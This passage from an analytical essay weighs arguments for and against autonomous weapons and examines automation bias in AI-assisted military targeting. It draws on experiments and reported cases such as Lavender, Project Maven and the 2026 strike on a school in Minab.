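The fourth advantage is that a machine would not be under stress, which can lead people to fit what they learn to what they expect. Psychologists call this scenario fulfilment, and Arkin cites the view that it contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 by the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, who expected an attack. But image classifiers can misread a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. One classifier took a school bus altered in this way for an ostrich.

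Only an autonomous weapon can choose without emotion and at a speed no person can match, which could save many lives. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin suggests that if machines could follow the law better than soldiers, armies might have a moral duty to use them. Arkin compares this to Human Rights Watch's view in 2003 that armies had a duty to use precision-guided weapons in cities. The proposal is narrower than its critics sometimes suppose. Arkin proposes that machines work alongside soldiers on limited tasks in wars between states. Arkin also expects progress to come "not soon and not easily" and supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards.

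### Heller on the imaginary soldier

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller argues that most critics compare real machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, keeps anger out of his decisions and then carries them out. Heller says decades of psychological research have found nobody like this, least of all in combat, where people are tired, frightened and short of information.

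Heller also thinks that critics exaggerate how much understanding the law requires. Human Rights Watch has argued that a machine can't tell combatants from civilians because it can't read their intentions. But a soldier in enemy uniform is generally a lawful target whatever he intends, even if he is asleep far from the front, and a camera and a classifier can recognise a uniform. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually follow the law better than soldiers do. The law might then require states to use these weapons, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to take constant care to spare civilians.

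Heller is right that a fair comparison sets machines against soldiers as they are. But evidence that soldiers judge badly doesn't show that any machine judges better. Nor is a uniform enough to identify a lawful target, since the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow observes that a wounded man lying apart from his unit may look much like a man lying in ambush, and that a ship whose whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat can have the same radar profile as one about to fire. People often recognise such situations from their knowledge of how others behave. Sparrow accepts that machines might become more reliable than people against submarines, aircraft or tanks in a defined area, but considers surrender and injury a problem even there.

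Sparrow also questions the standard. If an army negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it can't excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three. Civilians have a right not to be killed deliberately or carelessly, and in that sense the standard is perfection. Soldiers rarely meet it, but we can reasonably demand that they do, because they are free to comply. Sparrow thinks only someone who cares only about the number of dead could defend sending a machine that nobody can reasonably expect to comply.

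That is a good answer to an army that excuses its crimes by citing worse ones. It is less convincing for a commander who must send either soldiers or machines into a town tonight. She can demand perfection of her soldiers, but she knows that some will fall short and that the people in the town will suffer for it. She needs a way to compare the risks each choice would impose on those people, and it should consider more than the total number of deaths.

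### Is the risk fair?

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) compare autonomous weapons to engineered structures such as bridges. They agree with Sparrow that a lower death toll can't by itself justify killing someone who has a right to live. But engineers impose some risk of death on people all the time. A bridge should withstand ordinary floods, though perhaps not one that comes every 300 years, and if that flood destroys a well-built bridge, nobody is to blame for the deaths. They call the required degree of reliability a "tolerance level" and ask whether a weapon could have one that allowed some mistakes, such as an attack on one civilian for every hundred combatants.

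One objection is that such a weapon protects the attacker's soldiers by shifting danger onto enemy civilians. Simpson and Müller respond by adapting an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death.

| Policy | Risk to each person afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
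| Endanger some to protect the rest | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Remove the risk for half, halve it for the others | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Protecting most people by exposing a million others to five times their original risk saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it seems wrong because the million are endangered for the benefit of the rest. Removing the risk for half the people and reducing it for the other half is also unequal, but nobody has the same complaint because everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons could resemble this last policy, with the attacker's soldiers facing no risk and the enemy's civilians facing less than before. A dam similarly exposes the villagers below it to a new danger, that it will burst, but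 they are safer overall if they were more likely to drown in natural floods before it was built.

Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions. The risk to enemy civilians must be lower than it would be if only soldiers fought, and it must be as low as the technology allows. They sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban," which would require governments to test and license each weapon.

The argument makes fairness to the victims central without requiring that a person choose them, and if its conditions hold, a civilian seems to have no complaint about risk left. But a lower average risk can hide the unfairness that Simpson and Müller want to exclude. One of their examples is a machine that hunts the pick-up trucks with heavy machine guns that Islamic State used in Syria. Imagine a district of 100,000 civilians who would each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of being killed if soldiers did the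 fighting, or 100 expected deaths. The machines cut the risk to 1 in 3,000 for 99,000 of them, but the other 1,000 are well-diggers who drive pick-ups with drilling gear on the back, and their risk rises twentyfold to 1 in 50. Expected deaths fall to 33 + 20 = 53. By Simpson and Müller's own reasoning this would still be unfair, because they hold that whoever imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person. The machines would have to lower the risk for every identifiable group, which is much harder to show than a lower average.

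The comparison also assumes the war would otherwise be the same. If machines halved the civilian deaths in each attack but made attacks so cheap that an army carried out three times as many, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that a country may be more willing to fight if its weapons spare its own soldiers, and leave the question open. Heller calls this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, but adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

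### What evidence would settle the comparison?

Whether machines lower the risk to civilians is a factual question. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which gives the International Committee of the Red Cross's conclusions from a meeting with independent experts, calls claims of reduced risk contentious because they lack supporting evidence. It adds that precision depends on how people use a weapon as well as on its design, since an accurate missile does not protect someone the attacker has wrongly identified.

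The recent cases from Ukraine don't provide the missing comparison. The account of the attack near Bakhmut doesn't explain how the dead were identified. Three civilians died in Zaporizhzhia, but without knowing how many such drones Russia launched and what its human pilots would have hit on the same flights, it's impossible to calculate the drones' error rate and compare it with the pilots'.

Even a complete count of attacks could mislead, because commanders are likely to send machines where the task is easy. In these invented figures, an attack is wrongful if it hits someone or something that the law protects:

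| Place | Wrongful attacks by machines | Wrongful attacks by soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Open country | 18 of 900 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Towns | 12 of 100 (12%) | 72 of 900 (8%) |
| Both together | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 73 of 1,000 (7.3%) |

The machines do worse than the soldiers both in open country and in towns. They seem more than twice as reliable overall only because they operated mostly where there were few civilians to hit.

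A useful study would compare attacks by soldiers and by machines on the same kinds of target in the same kinds of place. It would count the times a soldier or a machine rightly held fire, as well as the machines that crashed on the way to the target. People independent of the army would have to identify the dead, because an army that records every dead man as a combatant will find few errors. The soldiers should also have the same sensors as the machines, since otherwise the study would attribute the effect of better sensors to the machines' choices.

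Testers would also need a great many attacks to show that a weapon is very reliable. If each attack has a probability *p* of being wrongful, the probability of *n* attacks in a row without a wrongful one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For that to fall to 5 per cent, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. So to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers would need some 3,000 attacks without an error. Even this number is enough only if errors are independent and the enemy doesn't change its behaviour. Neither is likely in a war, where thousands of weapons may run the same software and the enemy will look for ways to fool it.

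### The argument from dignity

Even a perfect study would not settle some objections. Heller quotes a 2016 chapter in which Christof Heyns wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than a person. Heyns thought a person should make each decision afresh. But it is also hard to dismiss the case for machines that follow the law better than people. In the 2013 report that called for a moratorium, Heyns had allowed that there could be an obligation to use them.

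In a 2016 talk to diplomats, which the ICRC quotes, Heyns said that the targets of such weapons become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The ICRC describes this as a concern about process. It matters whether a person is killed, but also how, including how the decision was made.

Sparrow looks for the foundation of this idea in the work of the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that people must treat even their enemies as persons. A soldier who asks whether the man in front of him is a combatant accepts that the answer might be no, and that the man would then have a right to be left alone. The asking is itself a form of respect. Together, Heyns, the Red Cross and Sparrow suggest an argument like this:

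1. Anyone who deliberately kills a person, even in war, owes it to that person to recognise what is being taken and to consider whether there is reason not to take it.
2. Only someone who understands what a human life is worth can do this.
3. An autonomous weapon has no such understanding.
4. When the weapon selects a target, no human being considers that target either.
5. So the person dies without the recognition that was owed, and this is a wrong even if the law permitted the killing.

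These steps don't depend on the machine's error rate. The argument also applies most directly to combatants, as the Red Cross points out, whereas the case for machines concerns civilians. A soldier killed because a machine correctly identified him isn't counted as an error, so reducing errors doesn't address the objection to a machine choosing to kill him. Arkin can therefore be right about civilians while Heyns is right about combatants.

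### Shells, mines and bombs

Critics reply that the fourth step describes much of modern war. Heller mentions the crew of a B-52 releasing bombs from 25,000 feet, and the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, which seeks out any submarine within range. In a tactic called reconnaissance by fire, soldiers shoot at a place where the enemy may be hiding to see whether anyone shoots back. Sparrow adds that an officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates is unlikely to know whom it will kill, and that a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If these killings are acceptable even though nobody considered the victim, failing to consider the victim can't be what makes autonomous weapons wrong.

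A defender of the argument could accept that older weapons are wrong too. Sparrow observes that the comparison may simply make people more uneasy about those older weapons, and many states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. But the campaign against mines was mainly about the civilians they maimed, and hardly anyone who opposes autonomous weapons wants armies to give up artillery.

A better reply is that the gunner can't see the men in the trench. A drone that searches for people has a camera, and its picture of a man is clear enough for software to classify him as a man with a rifle, but the army has arranged for nobody to look at it. Choosing not to look at someone in plain view is different from failing to consider someone nobody could see. This narrower argument doesn't apply to the torpedo or the shell, and it is weaker where the enemy could easily jam a radio link, because then the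 army has a reason for not looking. It does apply to a drone that could have sent its picture to an operator in time.

But having a person look doesn't guarantee recognition. In the survey Arkin cites, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Heller points to "signature strikes", in which American drone crews killed groups of men because their behaviour fitted a pattern associated with terrorism, without knowing who they were. The crews could see these men but arguably still treated them as data. So a rule that a person must choose secures only the possibility of recognition. That possibility still matters, because an army can train people to take it seriously and punish those who don't.

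Heller also asks whether the victims would care. Someone under bombardment can't tell whether a person or a program aimed the bomb, and might even prefer a machine that doesn't hate his religion or his race. But people can be wronged in ways they never notice. Sparrow's example is the mutilation of corpses, which is a war crime because it shows contempt for the humanity of the dead, even though they don't suffer from it.

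Sparrow uses the same example to support the appeal to convention mentioned earlier, which is meant to hold even if the weapon is only the officer's tool. Sparrow argues that most people find killing by autonomous machines abhorrent, so an officer who uses one expresses contempt whether she means to or not. He admits that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics of these weapons might like, but thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty.

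Conventions can change, though. Simpson and Müller expect the horror to fade as robots become familiar, much as shoppers got used to self-service checkouts, and they note that artillery no longer seems an insulting way to kill. The revulsion may last, since killing is not much like shopping. But an argument from convention supports a ban only while the convention holds, and people might abandon it quickly if they learned that the machines were sparing civilians.

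A more ambitious reply holds that reducing errors is itself a way of showing respect. In The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, the retired American colonel C. Anthony Pfaff argues that respect concerns the reasons a killer takes into account, and that a machine can't put itself in its target's place. So he thinks the writer Paul Scharre misses the point in remarking that war has no tradition of a right to a dignified death. But Pfaff also borrows the political theorist Arthur Applbaum's principle that if a policy is sometimes to a person's advantage and never to his disadvantage, whoever follows it acts for his sake. An army that used more precise machines would therefore show respect for the people among whom it fought.

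This argument works for civilians whose risk falls, but not for the well-diggers, who are worse off. It also doesn't work for enemy soldiers, since a weapon that is better at finding them doesn't benefit them. Pfaff has a good reason to think that such weapons needn't disrespect civilians, but it doesn't answer the complaint on behalf of combatants.

### Can engineers aim at moral judgement?

Arkin's research programme treats ethical conduct as something to design. Engineers would translate the laws of war into rules that a computer can apply, and a component that Arkin calls an "ethical governor" would make the weapon follow them. The political theorist Elke Schwarz objects that moral judgement can't be engineered as a technical target. Engineers need a specification and a way to test whether the product meets it, but moral judgement may involve asking whether the specification itself is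 right.

Sparrow's criticism of the ethical governor helps to explain the difficulty. Whether a killing is murder depends on concepts such as intention, rights and legitimacy, and Sparrow thinks that no set of rules captures why murder is a great evil. Having the machine call a person whenever it meets a hard moral question doesn't help, because recognising that a question is hard takes much the same understanding as answering it.

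Arkin can reply that a weapon doesn't have to understand murder to commit fewer murders. It needs to behave well only within a narrow task, and a program that refuses to fire at anything without the heat signature of a tank may do that. This seems right as far as it goes, and Schwarz's objection doesn't show that machines can't reduce civilian deaths. But the objection does apply to inferring that a weapon acts ethically because it makes few errors, since an error rate covers only what someone decided to count. Testers can record how many protected people a weapon hit, but those records can't show whether the attack was worth making or whether a decent person would have let a frightened conscript run away.

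However, critics should be careful about resting their case on what machines can't do. In 2016 Sparrow thought that a computer could weigh military advantage against civilian harm only if it had something like human general intelligence. Software has come much closer to that since, and a system that can discuss the worth of an attack in plain English may soon give better advice on it than a tired officer. If so, critics would have to argue that giving good advice on a moral question is different from taking responsibility for the answer, which returns to Asaro's and Sparrow's arguments about who must decide.

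### The price of keeping the choice human

Suppose the evidence favoured the machines. In a campaign of 1,000 attacks, soldiers would wrongly kill 30 civilians and machines would kill 20, with nobody's risk increased. Anyone who holds that it would still be wrong to hand over the choice must accept that ten more civilians will die than if machines chose. Some defenders of this view accept that openly. Heller quotes a 2018 study in which Amoroso and colleagues say that no improvement in performance could override the demands of human dignity. Heller thinks such a view can't be refuted, because a person either accepts its premises or doesn't.

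The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object to autonomous weapons because a machine can't act for the right reasons. But Heller also quotes them as saying that if such weapons would cut civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000, this might well outweigh the objection. Their view is easier to believe than the absolute one, but it claims only that people ought to keep the choice unless too many would die as a result. Its defenders would have to explain how many is too many, and why saving 9,000 lives would justify giving up the choice if saving ten would not.

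Accepting avoidable deaths for the sake of a principle isn't absurd in itself. Courts acquit defendants who are probably guilty because the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt, and some of those people go on to kill. Most citizens accept this because they don't want people imprisoned on a balance of probabilities. But the rule also protects them, since any of them might be falsely accused. In war, by contrast, following the dignity argument mainly protects enemy combatants, while the ten extra deaths are those of civilians, who had no say in the matter.

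Brian Williams has argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army's operations, which were far more destructive. Defenders of autonomous weapons have made similar appeals to what civilians would choose. Sparrow considers this consent worthless because it is coerced. The attacker in effect tells people to accept the machines or face soldiers. Sparrow is right that a choice between two threats can't justify either threat. But if the attack is going ahead anyway, and the people in its path would rather face the machines, it is strange to overrule them in the name of human dignity.

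The defender can keep the principle and still get some of the benefits of machine judgment. Much of the benefit that Arkin expects comes from attacks that don't happen, because the machine waits, sees more clearly or isn't angry. An army could let software block an attack that a person had ordered, but forbid it to start one. A person would still choose every killing, and the software would prevent some mistakes. The army would miss some lawful targets when the software wrongly blocked an attack, and the arrangement wouldn't help where a person is too slow to give the order. The clearest such cases are defences against incoming missiles, which many opponents of autonomous weapons already accept.

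## Does a person who approves a machine's proposal still decide?

Armies already use software that proposes attacks for a person to approve or reject. Formally that person decides, because no attack goes ahead without her approval. But she can approve a proposal without judging it, just as a head teacher can sign four hundred school reports in an afternoon without judging any of the pupils. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a person in the loop can become "ornamental", giving a reassuring appearance of control without affecting the decision.

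A practical test is whether the officer would probably have stopped a bad proposal. If so, her approval is a decision. If she would have approved it anyway, the software and the people who set it up determined the target, though she is still responsible for having signed.

### What approval has to include

To pass this test an officer needs four things:

- **Time** to examine the proposal and question it.
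- **Independent information**, meaning evidence other than the material that the software used.
- **Understanding of the system's limits**, so that she knows which kinds of proposal to doubt.
- **A real option to refuse**, without having to prove the machine wrong or suffering for it later. The French right to depart from a system's result is meant to protect this.

Independent information is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. An officer who has her own sources and catches four in five of the errors will approve 10 wrong targets. If she reads only the file that misled the software, she will probably approve nearly all 50, however long she spends on it.

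Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, weakens all four. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. They also cite a review that found people make more of these errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, so people may be worse at checking better software.

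Workload and fear of blame add to the problem. Where approval is routine, an officer has to explain a refusal, so refusing may not be the safer choice, even though people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.

| What she needs | Automation bias | Workload | Fear of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | She stops looking once the proposal seems plausible | The queue limits how long she can spend | She would have to explain the backlog |
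| Independent information | She reads other reports as confirming the proposal | She can't open other sources | Asking for more evidence looks like obstruction |
| Understanding of limits | A long run of correct proposals makes failure hard to imagine | She skips training and warnings | She keeps quiet about faults in a system that her superiors chose |
| Option to refuse | Refusing doesn't occur to her | Refusing takes longer than approving | If the man she spared kills someone, the log shows that she overruled the machine |

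The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. An officer who distrusted every proposal would decide no better than one who trusted them all, and either error can kill people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. In 2003, by contrast, two accidents with American Patriot missiles killed three people after an automated aid made an error and crews followed a practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

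Bode thinks that people who focus on the moment of approval miss much of what matters. In her account, people and machines have "distributed agency", which means that the capacity to decide and act arises from their interaction. Some ways of working leave more of that capacity to the person than others. She criticises armies for assuming that a machine's strengths make up for human weaknesses, when the combination creates new weaknesses, such as poor vigilance in people who mostly watch. Bode is right that software can shape a decision long before anyone approves it. But talk of machine agency can mislead in the same way as talk of machine autonomy, and Bode also stresses that designers' choices are built into such systems. Her argument is a good reason to look for human decisions made well before the approval.

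### Two experiments with civilians

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would change a simulated decision to kill on a machine's advice. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot, which had told them that it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

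| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Changing one's mind when somebody disagrees isn't foolish in itself. Suppose that there are two possible answers, that a person is right with probability *p* and her adviser with probability *r*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that she is right is

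*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*)]

This falls below one half only if *r* is greater than *p*, so she should switch only if the adviser is more reliable than she is. The online participants believed the robot was more reliable, rating its ability at the task at an average of 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85. But they had no evidence for this, because nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right. If the adviser is random, *r* is one half and the formula gives *p*, so a person who is right more than half the time should ignore the advice.

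*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings. They then received advice from a supposed human analyst or an algorithm, described as either well tested or still in testing. People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. That seems far below the rate in the robot experiment, but it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted them about half the time. If they hardly ever changed their answers after agreement, they did so in nearly half of the disagreements.

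Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with a little background in artificial intelligence were the most likely to change their answer after an algorithm's advice. Their predicted probability of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the way beginners in many subjects become overconfident. The differences are modest, and the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

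### Cadets and soldiers

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier public sample who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all the trials in which an algorithm gave advice, good or bad, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Based on a statistical model, the chance of following the advice when it was wrong was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm.

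Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and Kahn and colleagues conclude from this that aversion is far more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. They say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their count of 516 trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, which should be about 524 (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with such advice). They therefore seem to have included rounds in which the algorithm repeated the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

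The cadets' better record fits the idea that training helps, but doesn't prove it. They were also much better at the task beforehand, with 77 per cent correct in practice rounds against 52 per cent for the public, and they took the survey three years later.

*Black Box Warfare*, published in July 2026, comes closer to real targeting. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a targeting system in use and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. More detailed information removed the difference.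 Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, though he stresses that this is a single study.

The result counts against the belief that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. But the study compared advice from software with advice from a human analyst. A soldier who trusted the analyst too much and the software slightly less would appear averse to algorithms while still approving bad strikes. It is also unclear whether the extra detail improved people's judgement or only made them more willing to approve.

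Advice can affect moral judgements as well as identifications. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. When their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of them changed their answer, with almost the same share for the robot (49 per cent) as for the human (48 per cent). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again. Neither recommendation contained new facts. An officer who must decide for herself how much weight to give a civilian life, as in the bridge example, may therefore still adopt the weight implied by whichever recommendation she read last. But no group answered the question repeatedly without advice,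 so some of the cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

There is less evidence on senior officers. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what makes them trust such systems, but their answers may not reflect how they use them.

### What simulations leave out

Nobody dies in an experiment, and the participants know that researchers are watching. Real stakes might make people more careful. Even simulated stakes seem to have had this effect, since Holbrook and colleagues found participants less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. But no participant had spent weeks approving strikes at night while a superior pressed them to work faster.

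The advice in the robot and aircraft experiments was also wrong about half the time. An army would soon discard software that was wrong so often. The systems it keeps will usually be right, and the earlier research found the most automation bias in people using such systems.

Experiments also show participants what they have to judge, whereas targeting software may determine which targets an officer sees. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap". In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the software has already filtered out the alternatives and shows her one "best" target. Even if she is sceptical about that target, she may never learn what else she could have chosen.

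### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported on Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected members of armed groups. Six intelligence officers told them Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten.

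If this is accurate, the people giving approval did not decide whether each man was a fighter. Checking that someone is male would expose an error only when the software had marked a woman. There was also time to check more carefully, despite the number of cases. Sixty analysts working eight hours a day could spend 20 minutes on each of 37,000 cases and finish in 26 days.

The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, a magazine for Jewish lawyers, defends the army's use of such systems in more detail. It says standing procedures require steps to confirm that a target is military and to reduce harm to civilians, and that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. The article also names automation bias as a challenge.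 These procedures would answer the accusation if officers followed them, but their existence doesn't show how long anyone spent on a case.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. Drawing on a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders would accept. If they are right, the junior officers did not give approval thoughtlessly, but the choice of threshold was the important decision. If a commander accepts a system that is wrong in one case in ten, about 3,700 of 37,000 people will be marked by mistake, and they will stay marked unless somebody later catches the errors.

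### Maven and a thousand targets in a day

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017. Google withdrew in 2018, and Palantir has been the main industrial partner since soon afterward. The resulting Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and communications into a single picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes munitions and angles of attack. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which twenty people using the system performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than two thousand had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

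The United States used Maven extensively in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to The Decoder, the system, which had Anthropic's language model Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

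A single team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one after another, would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten teams working in parallel would have about 14 minutes per target, and fifty would have about 72 minutes. These times would halve if each team worked only twelve hours of the day.

The figure alone doesn't prove neglect, because staff may have studied many of the targets for months before the war and may have rejected some of the suggestions. It doesn't prove care either, even if many teams shared the work. Sharing saves time only at the stages that are divided among teams, so if one general had to approve every strike, she would still have had 86 seconds for each. More time also wouldn't help if the file was outdated. To judge the reviews, an outsider would need to know how many people worked at each stage, what they looked at and how often they rejected a target.

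### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from about 150 to 175, and most of the dead were children. The mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

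Reports disagree about how far software was to blame. According to a *Los Angeles Times* account summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site, which the United States had classified as a naval facility, had changed. Nobody involved in the strike saw the analyst's note, partly because the computer systems that held the information weren't connected. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also attribute the strike to people working with old information. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, but someone who didn't compare them with older images had little reason for doubt.

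Bloomberg reported a larger role for software. EconoTimes cites it for the claim that Maven recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, relays Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. According to that account, officials listed over-reliance on artificial intelligence, flawed intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts as causes. The newsletter's headline presents AI as the only cause.

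President Trump at first blamed Iran. The White House said all the campaign's targets were legitimate. The Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that by early July the administration had not directly accepted blame. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* suggests that a chatbot did not play a decisive part. In late November, Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

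The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a human made the final call. He is probably right, but we learn little from that, because a person makes the final call whenever an army uses decision-support software as intended. An old record can mislead an officer with or without a computer. It matters more whether anyone who approved the strike had information that could have contradicted the record. Such information was easy to find. According to Air Force Times, a Reuters investigation found that the school had its own website and was active on social media. If the officer saw only the old classification, she had nothing to check it against, and more time with the same file would not have saved the children.

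Software may still have contributed. If analysts used to compare old and new images during the hours that planning took, and stopped because Maven cut the work to minutes, it is fair to call that over-reliance. The logs could show who first nominated the site, which images the approving officer had, and whether anyone asked for newer ones. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

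The wider record doesn't yet support the claim that such systems protect civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Deaths could have risen because of more fighting rather than worse choices, so the rise doesn't show that Maven was the cause. But Palantir now emphasises civilian protection in its marketing, as TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports, and it ought to be able to support that claim.

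### Would the remedies work?

Some evidence supports **training**, since the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. But Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short course could backfire by taking people from ignorance to the level of knowledge at which they rely on algorithms most. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) recommends rigorous training and an officer in each unit who spreads knowledge of the systems and reports mishaps. Training can teach an officer that records go out of date, but she still needs current information to check them against.

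A slower tempo is the greatest disadvantage when the target is a missile launcher that may drive away. It matters much less when the target is a building, particularly on the opening day of a war whose date the attacker chose. An army could reasonably refuse to approve any fixed target without a recent image and a search of public sources.

Shereshevsky gives another reason to slow down, even if every approval is careful. Commanders may attack lawful targets but don't have to, and in the past they often couldn't find them all. People might identify a hundred targets in a year, while software could produce fifty a day. Each officer may then make a sound decision about one target while nobody decides whether the total destruction is justified. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest presuming a strike unlawful if software assisted it and civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.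 Shereshevsky admits that this presumption might encourage defenders to hide among civilians, and that an army full of hatred might cause as much destruction without the software.

An army could require the officer to record what evidence she had apart from the machine's recommendation. The record would help investigators, and an officer with nothing to write might withhold approval. Under pressure, though, people will paste in the same sentence each time or have the software write it. A better check might be to plant false proposals, as airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. If officers approved most of the planted targets, the army would know that their approval was a poor safeguard. The test would require a dependable way to stop strikes on those targets.

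**Requiring an independent human assessment first** is close to what Holbrook and colleagues recommend. They suggest giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. But their participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Forming an opinion first offers little protection if the officer can drop it without consequence. The procedure would be stronger if she worked from different sources than the machine, and if disagreements went to a third person who didn't know which answer was the machine's. That would take up much of the time that armies bought the software to save, so they would probably reserve it for strikes near civilians.

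## In what sense could people become subordinate to machines?

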